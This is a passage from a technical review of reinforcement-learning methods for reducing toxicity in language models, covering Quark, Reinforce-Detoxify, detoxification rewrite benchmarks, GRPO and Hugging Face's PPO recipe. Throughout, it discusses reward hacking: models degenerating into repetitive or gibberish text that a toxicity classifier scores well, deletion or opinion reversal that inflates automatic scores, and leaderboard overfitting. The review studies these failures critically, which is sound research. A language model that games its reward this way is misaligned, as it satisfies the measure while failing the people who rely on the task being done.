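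Raters saw no loss of quality either. They found Quark's text more relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's in 22 percent of comparisons and less relevant in 14 percent. They found it more fluent in 26 percent and less fluent in 19 percent. These leads are within the margin of error, whereas Xu and colleagues found clear losses with GeDi and PPLM. Quark also did better than PPO on both measures. The raters could not have noticed a narrowing of the model's range, such as the drop in word-pair diversity from 0.85 to 0.80, because they never saw all 25 continuations of a prompt together.

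### Polite and sometimes evasive samples

The appendix prints continuations of four prompts by all seven models. No sample from Quark or PPO repeats itself. Quark's samples are grammatical and bland. For example, after "what really matters is that you are into her", Quark continues with "and that you have a strong commitment to the relationship".

Another prompt begins, "The reason why the Muslims were unable to". GPT-2's continuation describes an execution and a slaughter. The model trained with Quark generated a continuation in which they could not establish the first city in North Africa because they "did not have the infrastructure to support a city". This explanation is historically poor, but in this example at least, the model did not avoid writing about Muslims.

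Quark's continuation of the prompt about President Obama's support for hate crimes legislation looks more like evasion. The DExperts and DAPT continuations both mention LGBT people, while Quark's states only that Obama would make sure "that the law is applied fairly". But GPT-2's own continuation doesn't mention them either, and a single sample from each model can't show a tendency.

Lu and colleagues did not report how often identity terms appeared before and after training, but they released their trained models and code, so other researchers could still measure this.

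The clearest repetition in the appendix comes from a different experiment, which used Quark to make a smaller GPT-2 less repetitive. The reward measured how varied its word sequences were. Before this training, when given an opening about a military officer, the model writes that he was promoted to lieutenant colonel year after year. After training, it writes that he was promoted to major general, then to lieutenant colonel, then to colonel, and then moved through a series of staff posts. Training made the wording more varied, but the text is still a list of promotions. Human raters nevertheless scored the trained model's writing higher overall, at 2.77 out of 5 compared with 1.96.

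## Reinforce-Detoxify: a reward classifier trained to reduce identity bias, 2022

Lu and colleagues used Perspective's scores and so inherited its biases. Faal and Schmitt (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to correct the bias in the reward before training a language model on it. They were responding to evidence that earlier methods had pushed models away from identity terms and raised the loss more for some groups than for others. Their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, lowered toxicity scores a great deal, but it is much less clear that the corrected reward protected writing about minorities.

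### One classifier, six tasks

Reinforce-Detoxify gets its reward from a BERT model trained on Civil Comments to perform six tasks at once. The model predicts whether a comment is toxic, which kinds of toxicity it contains (such as threats or insults), and whether it mentions gender, religion, race or sexual orientation. The six tasks share all of BERT's layers except the last, and only the toxicity output is used as the reward.

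Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, explain why this might help. An ordinary classifier trained on the comment "gay people are gross and universally hated" learns only that the comment is toxic, and it can attribute the toxicity to any word, including "gay". A classifier that must also detect mentions of gay people has to represent those mentions separately from toxicity. Its toxicity output can then depend on "gross and universally hated" alone.

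The extra tasks make it easier for the classifier to separate identity from toxicity, but they don't penalize it for using identity to predict toxicity. The group a comment mentions still helps to predict the label, because in Civil Comments about 28 percent of the comments that mention black people are toxic, compared with 9 percent of those that mention Christians.

Vaidya and colleagues found less bias with identity tasks, but no gain when the extra tasks were kinds of toxicity. They also tripled the weight of harmless comments that mention an identity, which directly penalizes false alarms and may explain part of the improvement. Faal and Schmitt describe no such weighting. *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021) reports that training on kinds of toxicity alone reduced false alarms for six of nine identity groups, though its overall gains were under 0.3 percent.

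### Did the correction work?

The best evidence comes from an earlier version of the classifier, described in *Domain Adaptation Multi-task Deep Neural Network for Mitigating Unintended Bias* (Faal, Yu and Schmitt, 2021). The paper used Borkan and colleagues' measure, the chance that a harmless comment about a group scores lower than a toxic comment from the rest of the data. It rose from 0.926 to 0.952 for sexual orientation, which means about a third fewer ranking errors, and from 0.933 to 0.948 for race, about a fifth fewer. The earlier version also had extra pretraining on the comments, but most of the gain on the paper's overall bias measure came from the additional tasks.

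The 2022 paper has no such figures for the classifier that actually supplied the reward. It reports only overall accuracy, with and without the five extra tasks:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Toxic comments missed, per 100 | False alarms, per 100 toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 0.831 | 0.711 | 29 | 14 |
| Six tasks | 0.888 | 0.901 | 10 | 11 |

The last two columns follow from precision and recall. Most of the improvement was in catching toxic comments. False alarms, which push a language model away from harmless subjects, fell by only about a fifth, and the paper doesn't report how many of them concerned identity terms.

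The training data may also make both classifiers look better than they are. Faal and Schmitt counted a comment as toxic if at least half its raters did, and as non-toxic only if none did. This removed about 396,000 comments, or 22 percent of the total, that only a minority of raters had called toxic. These disputed comments probably include many decent remarks on touchy subjects.

The team never trained GPT-2 against the toxicity-only classifier, which would have been the most useful comparison. Without it, there is no way to tell whether the extra tasks changed the language model's writing.

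### A penalty that aims for 18 nats

During reinforcement learning, the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts by up to 20 tokens. The team used PPO and compared each sampled continuation's reward with that of the continuation GPT-2 produced by always picking the most probable token. This removed the need for a second network to predict rewards.

The KL penalty adjusts itself during training, by a rule that Faal and Schmitt adapted from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*:

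e = KL/18 − 1, limited to the range from −0.1 to 0.1

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The 18 is in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. β starts at 0.1 and can change by at most 1 percent per update. The paper calls 18 nats a maximum tolerance, but the rule makes it a target, because β keeps falling while the model is less than 18 nats from the original, which reduces the penalty for moving further.

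Eighteen nats over 20 tokens averages 0.9 nats per token. Since e^0.9 is about 2.5, a typical token in the trained model's text would be about 2.5 times as likely under that model as under the original GPT-2. These factors multiply over a continuation. Ziegler and colleagues, who trained a larger GPT-2 on human preferences about style, chose much lower targets.

| Training goal | Target | Tokens | Nats per token | How much likelier a typical text becomes |
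|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid description (Ziegler and colleagues) | 6 nats | 24 | 0.25 | 400 times |
| Positive sentiment (Ziegler and colleagues) | 10 nats | 24 | 0.42 | 22,000 times |
| Non-toxic text (Faal and Schmitt) | 18 nats | 20 | 0.90 | 66 million times |

Picking the best of K ordinary samples moves a model by at most log K − (K − 1)/K nats, which is 1.4 nats for the ten samples that Xu and colleagues drew. Moving it by 18 nats this way would require picking the best of about 180 million samples.

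A target of 18 nats doesn't rule out a complete collapse, in which the trained model always answers a prompt with the same continuation. Its KL divergence on that prompt would then be minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the original model gave that continuation. For a 20-token continuation, this would be 18 nats if the original model gave each token a probability of about 41 percent. Most sentences are less predictable than that, but a phrase that has already repeated a few times is often more predictable.

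### What happened without the penalty

Faal and Schmitt also trained GPT-2 without the penalty, and the five continuations they print are all degenerate. After "I see a Black woman with", the model wrote "a positive influence on the relationship with the relationship" and kept repeating the last words. Two others ended in strings of "cour" and "prec". None of this text is toxic, so a toxicity classifier is unlikely to give it a poor score.

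Quark had hardly changed when Lu and colleagues removed its KL penalty, probably because it kept training on samples from all five reward groups, which PPO doesn't do. The repetition looks like reward hacking or distribution collapse, but the paper gives no toxicity scores for this version, so readers can't check whether the repetitive text received a higher reward than plain sentences would have.

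de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, met the same problem when they used PPO to train Llama 2, a much larger model, against classifiers of style. They discarded every run that ended more than 20 nats from the original, because in their experience larger values went with repetitive reward hacking. Faal and Schmitt's target is just under that limit, though the two aren't strictly comparable, since KL divergence depends on the length of the text.

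The version with the penalty produced readable but oddly businesslike samples. The sentence about the Black woman continues with "a large family", then drifts to methods of communication and information "about room". In another sample, someone is an adviser responsible for a team's budget, and in a third, a woman should help with "growing another company". The samples suggest that the model had moved toward the language of offices and news reports, though five are too few to establish a pattern.

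### Large gains on Perspective's scores

The main test used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts that had been kept out of training. Each model continued every prompt 20 times, and Perspective scored the continuations.

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.6997 | 0.2344 |
| PPLM | 0.6567 | 0.3366 |
| DExperts | 0.6675 | 0.2157 |
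| DAPT | 0.4535 | 0.1390 |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | 0.0400 | 0.0050 |

If every prompt within each category, toxic or non-toxic, had the same chance of producing a toxic continuation, the rate of toxic continuations would have fallen from one in 17 to one in 490 for toxic prompts, and from one in 75 to one in 4,000 for non-toxic ones.

Reinforce-Detoxify's lead over the other methods is less trustworthy than its improvement on GPT-2. DExperts lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by only 8 percent in this comparison, but by three quarters in Lu and colleagues' table. PPLM made GPT-2 worse. The smaller model may partly explain these results, but the baselines could also have been poorly tuned.

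Perspective had no part in the reward, so its scores are a better test than Lu and colleagues' automatic scores. If GPT-2 had kept writing as much toxic text as before and only learned to phrase it so that BERT missed it, Perspective would also have had to miss about 28 of every 29 toxic continuations it would previously have flagged. That is unlikely for a separately built classifier, so most of the drop is probably real. Some of it could still come from a shift toward insults that both classifiers miss.

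### Two classifiers with a common background

Perspective and the reward model are separate, but they are not independent. Conversation AI, the Google research initiative that built Perspective's models, also added the toxicity and identity labels to Civil Comments. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that Perspective was trained on Wikipedia comments and samples from other online communities. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes data sets like Civil Comments as the basis of Perspective.

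Classifiers trained on similar data can make similar mistakes, such as the inflated toxicity scores for identity terms that Dixon and colleagues had traced to the training comments. When Vaidya and colleagues ran harmless template sentences through Perspective, it classified them all correctly but gave those containing "gay", "lesbian" or "bisexual" higher toxicity scores than the researchers expected.

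A held-out classifier can detect text that exploits a quirk of one network, but not nonsense or avoidance of a subject that both networks tend to score as toxic. This limitation matters most for the harm that Faal and Schmitt wanted to prevent.

The paper has no human evaluation, which could have caught both problems. Ziegler and colleagues found that a classifier can be a poor substitute for human judgment. They trained two models to write positive text, one with a sentiment classifier for product reviews and the other with human comparisons, and people preferred the second model's text 77 percent of the time.

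### Results by group

Faal and Schmitt used BOLD (Bias in Open-Ended Language Generation Dataset), a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia, to test the model on text about particular groups. Perplexity here is measured on the generated text.

| Prompts about | Toxicity probability, GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, trained | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.525 | 0.022 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
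| Men | 0.434 | 0.020 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 0.374 | 0.018 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 0.447 | 0.018 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 0.375 | 0.034 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 0.430 | 0.020 | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religions | 0.453 | 0.020 | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity fell steeply for every group, and the gap between African and European Americans disappeared. The toxicity probability for Asian Americans started level with that for European Americans but ended almost twice as high, although both final figures are low. The results for Latino Americans are all whole percentages, which suggests only about 100 prompts, so 0.020 may represent just two prompts.

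Perplexity stayed close to GPT-2's except on religion, where it rose by 34 percent. Faal and Schmitt concede that the text on the religion prompts fitted ordinary writing less well. The size of the rise is uncertain because the paper gives GPT-2 the same perplexity, 71.18, for religion and for women, and one of the two may be a copying error. For the three minority ethnic groups, perplexity fell by 3 to 9 percent, which could mean the text was more fluent or more repetitive. The paper reports no diversity scores that would show which.

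### Harmless text about a group, or text about something else

Toxicity probability doesn't measure whether the model can still cover topics related to different identities, although Faal and Schmitt present the BOLD test as a check on this. The prompt supplies the mention of the group, and the model can drop the subject at once. For example, a model that followed every sentence about a Muslim politician with a remark about office budgets would score almost perfectly.

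The test should count harmless mentions of identity groups in freely written text before and after training. A count of all identity terms is a start, but it also falls when a successful method removes hostile mentions. Suppose the original model mentions gay people in 100 of 10,000 freely written texts, and human readers find 25 of these toxic. If training removes only the toxic texts, about 75 texts will still mention gay people. If only 20 do, the model has started to avoid the subject, even if its toxicity score is good.

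When a prompt names a group, readers could judge whether the continuation is still about that person or group. The same prompts with the identity word removed would show how much the model drifts off topic in general. Running both tests on two GPT-2 models trained to the same final KL divergence, one against the six-task classifier and one against the toxicity-only classifier, would show whether correcting the reward helped.

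## Rewriting toxic sentences: deletion as a way to a good score

Checking automatically whether a continuation has stayed on its subject is hard, because so many different continuations would be acceptable. Rewriting is easier to check because the system should return a harmless sentence with the same meaning as the toxic one it was given, and the two can be compared. Rewriting is also the natural place to look for shortened outputs, since a system can get a good score from a toxicity classifier by removing words. Most of the earlier studies used continuations of about 20 tokens, so their outputs could not differ much in length.

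A rewrite can be shorter without being worse, because many swearwords add nothing to the meaning, and people delete them too. In ParaDetox, a data set of about 12,000 toxic English sentences with rewrites by crowd workers, the average length drops from 12.1 words to 10.4. Deletion does harm when it removes words needed to convey the speaker's point.

### The joint score

Researchers usually rate each rewrite on three scales from 0 to 1, multiply the ratings, and average the products over all n test sentences:

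J = (1/n) · Σ (non-toxicity · similarity · fluency)

A toxicity classifier supplies the first factor. For the second, a neural network converts the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is close to 1 when the network represents the two sentences almost identically. The third factor comes from a classifier that detects grammatical sentences or from a comparison with a human rewrite.

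Because the factors multiply, a perfect rating on one scale can't make up for a very low one on another. Take the sentence "Closing the library is an idiotic plan", with invented ratings for three rewrites:

| Rewrite | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Closing the library is a bad plan." | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| "Closing the library." | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
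| "Okay." | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A system rewarded only on the first column would do best to answer "Okay." to everything. The product of the scores favors the faithful rewrite, because deletion lowers similarity much more than it raises non-toxicity.

This protection depends on the similarity measure. Suppose the system deletes only the offending word and writes "Closing the library is a plan." The deletion removes the criticism but keeps nearly all the words, so the embeddings may be very close. With a similarity of 0.93, the product is 0.98 · 0.93 · 1.00, or 0.91, the highest score of all.

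### High similarity, lost meaning

Something like this happened in tests on English. *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) proposed two systems that need no paired examples. ParaGeDi combines a paraphrasing model with small language models that steer it away from toxic wording, much as GeDi does. CondBERT uses BERT to replace toxic words with harmless ones. Dale and colleagues evaluated both with automatic measures that required no human rewrites.

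ParaDetox later compared these systems with a program that simply deletes swearwords and with BART, a text-to-text model trained on the paper's own data. People also judged 200 sentences, and the human joint score is the share that passed on all three counts.

| System | Automatic similarity | Human: same meaning | Automatic joint score | Human joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.93 | 44.5% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
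| CondBERT | 0.77 | 25.0% | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.71 | 41.5% | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.86 | 92.5% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Deletion had the highest automatic similarity of the four, but people thought it kept the meaning less than half the time. It turned "your types of examples are idiotic" into "your types of examples are." CondBERT did even worse, calling the examples "very interesting", which is fluent and polite but reverses the opinion. A system can therefore lose the meaning without shortening the sentence, and the automatic joint score was even worse at detecting this failure than at detecting deletion.

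### Deletion in nine languages

The TextDetox competition of 2024 repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 600 test sentences in each of nine languages (Dementieva, Moskovskiy et al., 2024, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*). The sentences contain vulgar or profane words but no direct hateful insults against people or groups, which should make them easier than usual to repair by deletion. One of the organizers' baselines deleted every word on a list for each language, ranging from 133 words for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian.

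The third factor in the automatic joint score was ChrF, which measures the overlap in short character sequences with a human rewrite. For the final ranking, crowd workers judged 100 rewrites per language. They chose whether the original or the rewrite was more offensive, decided whether the two had a similar meaning, and rated how well each text read.

The table shows the deletion baseline's results. Its ranks are among the systems that people judged (20 in English and Russian, 18 in the other languages), excluding the human rewrites.

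| Language | Automatic joint score (rank) | Human joint score (rank) | Automatic similarity | Human: same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.447 (14) | 0.470 (20) | 0.956 | 63% |
| Spanish | 0.319 (17) | 0.551 (13) | 0.972 | 83% |
| German | 0.362 (16) | 0.574 (13) | 0.989 | 99% |
| Chinese | 0.175 (4) | 0.426 (11) | 0.887 | 99% |
| Arabic | 0.456 (6) | 0.649 (9) | 0.974 | 92% |
| Hindi | 0.105 (17) | 0.653 (10) | 0.974 | 97% |
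| Ukrainian | 0.328 (16) | 0.598 (10) | 0.974 | 87% |
| Russian | 0.255 (18) | 0.491 (15) | 0.971 | 75% |
| Amharic | 0.270 (7) | 0.629 (8) | 0.979 | 100% |

The automatic score did not generally favor deletion. The baseline ranked higher by human judgment than by the automatic score in five languages and lower in four. Among the 18 systems that people judged in all nine languages, it came 15th by average automatic score and 12th by average human score. With only 100 sentences per language, a difference of one or two ranks could easily be chance.

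The English results are the clearest evidence against the similarity measure. Deletion had the highest automatic similarity of the 20 systems and the lowest human rating for meaning. Its joint score was held down by its non-toxicity score of 0.662, because the word list missed many toxic sentences. The winning team's non-toxicity score was 0.934. If deletion had matched that with its other two factors unchanged, its joint score would have been roughly 0.62, slightly above the winner's 0.60. The real figure would be lower, since a longer word list would also remove more of the text, but the calculation shows how little the similarity factor penalized deletion.

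The near-perfect ratings for meaning in some other languages are less impressive than they look. The German list had only 247 words, so the program probably left many sentences, and therefore their meaning, unchanged. On the human toxicity scale, where 0.5 means no difference between original and rewrite, German deletion scored 0.591. If no rewrite seemed more offensive than its original, people noticed an improvement in only about 18 percent of the German pairs, compared with 70 percent of the English ones.

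In Chinese, the toxicity classifier seems to have been at fault. It gave the human rewrites an average non-toxicity score of 0.266 and the deletion baseline 0.384, while people gave them 0.963 and 0.693. Optimizing for this classifier would therefore have favored deleting words where a person would rephrase.

### Choosing rewrites with the competition's own models

The automatic leaderboard was public, and Dementieva and colleagues warn that some teams optimized for its measures and may have overfitted to them. The winning team, SmurfCat, trained a multilingual text-to-text model, generated several rewrites of each sentence, and used toxicity and similarity models to pick the best. In English, it ranked first on the automatic score but eighth in the human evaluation. A team called cake, which gave a commercial chatbot a few examples to follow, ranked 18th on the automatic score and first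 in the human evaluation.

This reversal is weaker evidence of overoptimization than it seems. Part of cake's low automatic score came from ChrF, which is lower for a good rewrite if its wording differs from the human-written one. SmurfCat's English rewrites kept the meaning 90 percent of the time, and the team finished second in the human ranking over all languages. Selecting rewrites with the competition's measures may have exaggerated SmurfCat's lead, but it did not produce bad text.

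For the 2025 competition, the organizers changed the measures, which should have made deletion less attractive. A rewrite got full marks for non-toxicity if the classifier scored it as less toxic than the human rewrite, so deleting more words after that couldn't raise the non-toxicity score. The similarity score now also depended on how close the rewrite was to the human one. In the nine original languages, the deletion baseline came 18th of 20 systems on the automatic score, and 18th again when a language model trained on earlier human ratings rated meaning and toxicity. But in English it still had a higher automatic similarity score than any system except the one that copied the toxic sentence unchanged.

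### A toxicity reward with no term for meaning

None of these papers documents a trained policy that learned to shorten or empty its output. The evidence about deletion concerns a fixed rule and the design of the measures. A fixed rule doesn't respond to a reward, so it can't hack one and can only reveal a weakness that a trained model might exploit. Two groups trained rewriting models by reinforcement learning, but neither reports output lengths before and after training.

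Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024) entered the 2024 competition as MarSan_AI and described their system in *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*. They first trained a version of Mistral 7B, an open language model, on pairs of toxic sentences and human rewrites, then continued training with PPO. The reward was a classifier's non-toxic score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model.

The classifier came from the competition's organizers, so the automatic non-toxicity score was not an independent check. The classifier's raw score can also exceed 1 (the paper gives +3.5 as an example), so the reward can keep growing after a sentence is harmless.

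The classifier scores only the rewrite, so the KL penalty is the only part of the reward that depends on the original sentence. The supervised model had learned to produce faithful rewrites and would rarely output "Okay.", so a policy that gave this output would receive a large penalty. The penalty indirectly preserves meaning if its weight β is large enough, but the paper doesn't give the value of β.

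PPO changed the scores only slightly. On the English development set, non-toxicity rose from 0.796 to 0.808 and similarity from 0.875 to 0.890. In Russian, non-toxicity stayed at 0.80 while similarity rose from 0.77 to 0.79. If the model had begun to empty its outputs, similarity would have fallen. The small increases don't rule out the deletion of single words, though, since the English deletion baseline scored 0.956 for similarity.

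The human ratings are more reassuring. In English, raters judged that 98 percent of the PPO model's rewrites kept the meaning, more than for any other system and slightly more than for the human rewrites. Its joint score of 0.889 was the third best. In Russian, it kept the meaning 80 percent of the time and came seventh. People did not rate the supervised model, so it is unknown how much PPO contributed to these results. For future work, Najafi and colleagues suggest a reward for similarity, which would penalize lost meaning directly.

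### Adding similarity to the reward

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, did include such a term. They trained two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each toxic sentence, the model writes four candidates. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each candidate's reward and divides by the standard deviation, then makes the better candidates more likely and the worse ones less likely. The reward is

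R = λ · non-toxicity + similarity

where λ sets how much non-toxicity counts. The best results came with λ = 5.

Adding the scores protects less against deletion than multiplying them. With the invented ratings for the library sentence and λ = 5, the faithful rewrite scores 5 · 0.90 + 0.90 = 5.40, while the fragment "Closing the library." scores 5 · 0.98 + 0.60 = 5.50. The joint score would be much higher for the faithful rewrite. At λ = 1, the sum is also higher for the faithful rewrite, by 1.80 to 1.58. A large λ can therefore give deletion the higher score, at least when the classifier still rates the faithful version as somewhat toxic.

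Yu and colleagues added several other safeguards. Before GRPO, they trained each model on a fifth of the ParaDetox pairs, leaving out pairs with a similarity below 0.5. During GRPO, a KL penalty kept the policy close to this starting model, and clipping limited the size of each update. They evaluated the results on 671 test sentences, using different toxicity and similarity models from those in the reward.

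| Model | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| Llama, supervised on all pairs | 86.1 | 83.1 | 93.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama with GRPO | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |
| Qwen, supervised on all pairs | 90.3 | 83.1 | 90.2 | 66.9 |
| Qwen with GRPO | 93.7 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 68.3 |

GRPO made both models less toxic with hardly any change in similarity. Fluency, which was not part of the reward, was 3 to 5 points lower than with supervised training alone. Dropped words could explain this, because deletion often leaves broken sentences. But the GRPO models were about as fluent as the human rewrites, and a faithful rewrite also tends to keep the original's bad grammar. Without output lengths or human ratings, neither explanation can be ruled out.

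The experiments with λ are also evidence against a serious problem. Raising λ from 1 to 7 lowered similarity only from 84.5 to 82.6. Between 5 and 7, non-toxicity fell from 96.0 to 95.2, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the classifier used for the reward misses subtle toxicity that the one used for evaluation catches. If so, the drop would be an early sign of overoptimization, but it amounts to five sentences out of 671.

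The best evidence about empty outputs comes from a run that skipped the supervised stage. Llama often refuses to handle toxic text, and a refusal is like an empty rewrite because it keeps none of the meaning but would presumably pass a toxicity classifier. Llama refused 278 of the 671 sentences before any training and 99 after GRPO alone, so training with this reward made refusals less common.

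## Public training recipes and re-scoring with other classifiers, 2023 to 2026

Yu and colleagues used separate models to supply the reward and to judge the result. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a public recipe that later papers reused, is less clear about this separation. It is a guide to TRL, the company's free software library for training language models by reinforcement learning.

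### Hugging Face's recipe

The guide trains three open models, with 125 million, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. Each model continues openings from RealToxicityPrompts. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa scores the continuations, and PPO uses the scores to update the model. The guide keeps only openings with a toxicity score above 0.3, because the others rarely lead to toxic text and so give the model little to learn from.

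The RoBERTa classifier detects hate speech, which Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* defines as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation. This is narrower than Perspective's definition of toxicity, which also covers rudeness.

The classifier computes two raw numbers, called logits, one for "neutral" and one for "toxic", and turns the difference between them into a probability. The guide uses the "neutral" logit as the reward because training went more smoothly with it than with the probability or the logarithm of the toxicity score.

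A classifier's logit can keep growing after its probability has leveled off near 1. Suppose the classifier gives one text a 0.99 probability of being neutral and another 0.9999. The probabilities differ by about 0.01, while the "neutral" logits differ by 4.6 if the "toxic" logit is the same for both. In the formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty, with β = 0.2, using the probability as the reward raises the likelihood of the second text relative to the first by 5 percent, while using the logit multiplies it by about ten billion. A logit reward therefore needs a much larger β.

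In the test, each model generated a 30-token continuation for each of 400 toxic comments. The last column is calculated from the standard deviations in the guide, assuming the samples are independent.

| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after | Drop | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 0.1627 | 0.1148 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 0.1884 | 0.0916 | 0.097 | 0.019 |
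| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.1699 | 0.1510 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

The middle model's toxicity fell by half, or about five standard errors. The largest model's toxicity fell by less than the standard error, so the drop could easily be chance. The guide had frozen some of the largest model's layers to save memory, and Hugging Face suggests freezing fewer of them and using larger batches.

The guide also reports that the largest models were hard to train and collapsed easily when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was too high. This is weak evidence of reward hacking, because oversized updates can ruin a model under any reward, and the guide does not report whether the reward rose as the models collapsed.

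### An English test with a Danish judge

The guide measured toxicity with a tool from Hugging Face's Evaluate library that, by default, loads the same RoBERTa classifier that supplied the reward. If the guide used the default, its table shows only that PPO improved the score it was optimizing, and a model that had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes would have scored just as well.

But the guide may have used a different classifier. The script *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models*, by the GitHub user younesbelkada (2023), loads one called da-electra-hatespeech-detection instead of the default. It draws on the same test comments as the guide, and the guide's detoxified models belong to an account named ybelkada, so this script may well have produced the table.

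That classifier took no part in the training, but its makers built it for Danish. According to DaNLP's *Hate Speech Detection*, they developed it with Denmark's public broadcaster. The documentation of the Evaluate tool happens to include scores from both classifiers for the same two English sentences:

| Sentence | RoBERTa | Danish classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "she went to the library" | 0.0002 | 0.0176 |
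| "he is a douchebag" | 0.8564 | 0.0203 |

The Danish classifier barely distinguishes the insult from the trip to the library. If it did produce the guide's table, it must respond to some English text, since the averages there reach 0.19. This may be because English swearwords are common in Danish. If so, a lower score could mean that a model swears less, but would reveal little about whether it still insults people in other words.

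### Detoxification experiments of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used the Danish classifier for evaluation. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model by PPO with the same RoBERTa reward. Their method estimates how the final model would change if a given training sample were missing, then drops the samples that make the model worse. This worked better than ordinary PPO. They scored the outputs with the Danish classifier to guard against reward hacking, but it hardly detects English insults, so it is a weak safeguard.

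*Dr. Post-Training* provides the missing check by scoring new continuations of the same 500 prompts with four classifiers. Two are the RoBERTa reward model and the Danish classifier, on which the paper's main toxicity results rest, and the other two are English classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments. One method of selecting training data made the model about four times less toxic than ordinary PPO according to the Danish classifier, but about ten times less toxic according to the two Jigsaw classifiers, so the Danish classifier had understated the gain. Another group of variants failed to improve on ordinary PPO, with about the same toxicity under all four classifiers.

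This is a better held-out check than the one in Faal and Schmitt's study, where the reward model and Perspective learned from similar comments. The RoBERTa model learned from examples that people wrote to fool earlier versions of it, while the two English judge models learned from ordinary online comments, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Both kinds of data could still link identity terms to abuse.

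*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compares a text classifier with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input instead of its text. The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other. The preferred text was the one that either the text classifier or the probes scored as less toxic.

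The share of toxic outputs fell from 0.23 to 0.11 with the text classifier and to 0.14 or 0.15 with the probes. The probe runs therefore made the written text less toxic, even though their reward did not measure the text directly.

Training on the text classifier also made toxicity harder to detect from the activations. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. After this training, it dropped to 0.866 for probes that the training hadn't used, and to 0.770 for probes that the researchers trained afresh on the new model. Toxic outputs had become rarer and perhaps milder, which would make them harder for any probe to detect. Whatever the cause, a detector that works on the original model can become less reliable after detoxification, even if the training never used it.

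### Gibberish without a KL penalty

None of these comparisons between toxicity classifiers would reveal a model that writes inoffensive nonsense. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) report that the KL penalty in their toxicity experiment was important for avoiding a policy with low toxicity that wrote only gibberish.

Faal and Schmitt had printed gibberish from a model trained without the penalty but gave no toxicity scores for it. The 2024 paper describes the gibberish policy as low in toxicity, but it gives no samples or figures for such a run, so we can't tell how far the text had degenerated or whether it scored as less toxic than ordinary harmless sentences.

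The result is surprising because the method, called ALT, closely resembles Quark, whose perplexity worsened by less than 5 percent when Lu and colleagues removed its penalty. The two methods use the same starting model, the same number of prompts and sampling rounds, five reward groups and the same form of penalty. Training on all five groups probably helped protect Quark, but the ALT result suggests that this is not always enough.

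Several differences could explain why ALT needed the penalty:

- **Labels:** ALT marks the groups with ordinary words, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", while Quark adds new tokens that have no meaning before training.
- **Updates:** ALT makes 32,000 updates and Quark 8,000, although this matters less if ALT's batches were smaller.
- **Entropy bonus:** ALT's training objective rewards the model for spreading its probability over many tokens. Without a KL penalty, such a bonus can favor improbable words whatever the classifier does. It would explain the difference only if Quark had no comparable bonus.

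The entropy bonus can't be the whole explanation, because Abadal Lloret and colleagues used the same bonus when they trained a model to summarize forum posts. In that run they dropped the KL penalty and still got lower perplexity than with PPO. They suspect that the toxicity run needed the penalty because its starting model had no task-specific training and its task, continuing a few words of text, was open-ended. The summarization model had already learned from human-written summaries.

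The rewards also differ. The summarization reward came from a model of human preferences about summaries, which should penalize gibberish. A toxicity classifier isn't designed to penalize gibberish, so preventing it depends more on the KL penalty.

### Rewards for single sentences and tokens

PPO usually receives one toxicity score for a whole text. If one sentence out of three contains an insult, training also lowers the probability of the two harmless sentences. These errors tend to cancel out over many samples, but until then they can damage the model's writing.

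Wu and colleagues tested a finer reward. Write T for Perspective's toxicity score. The usual reward for a text y is 1 − T(y). In the finer version, each sentence gets its own reward as soon as the model has written it:

reward for sentence j = T(sentences 1 to j − 1) − T(sentences 1 to j)

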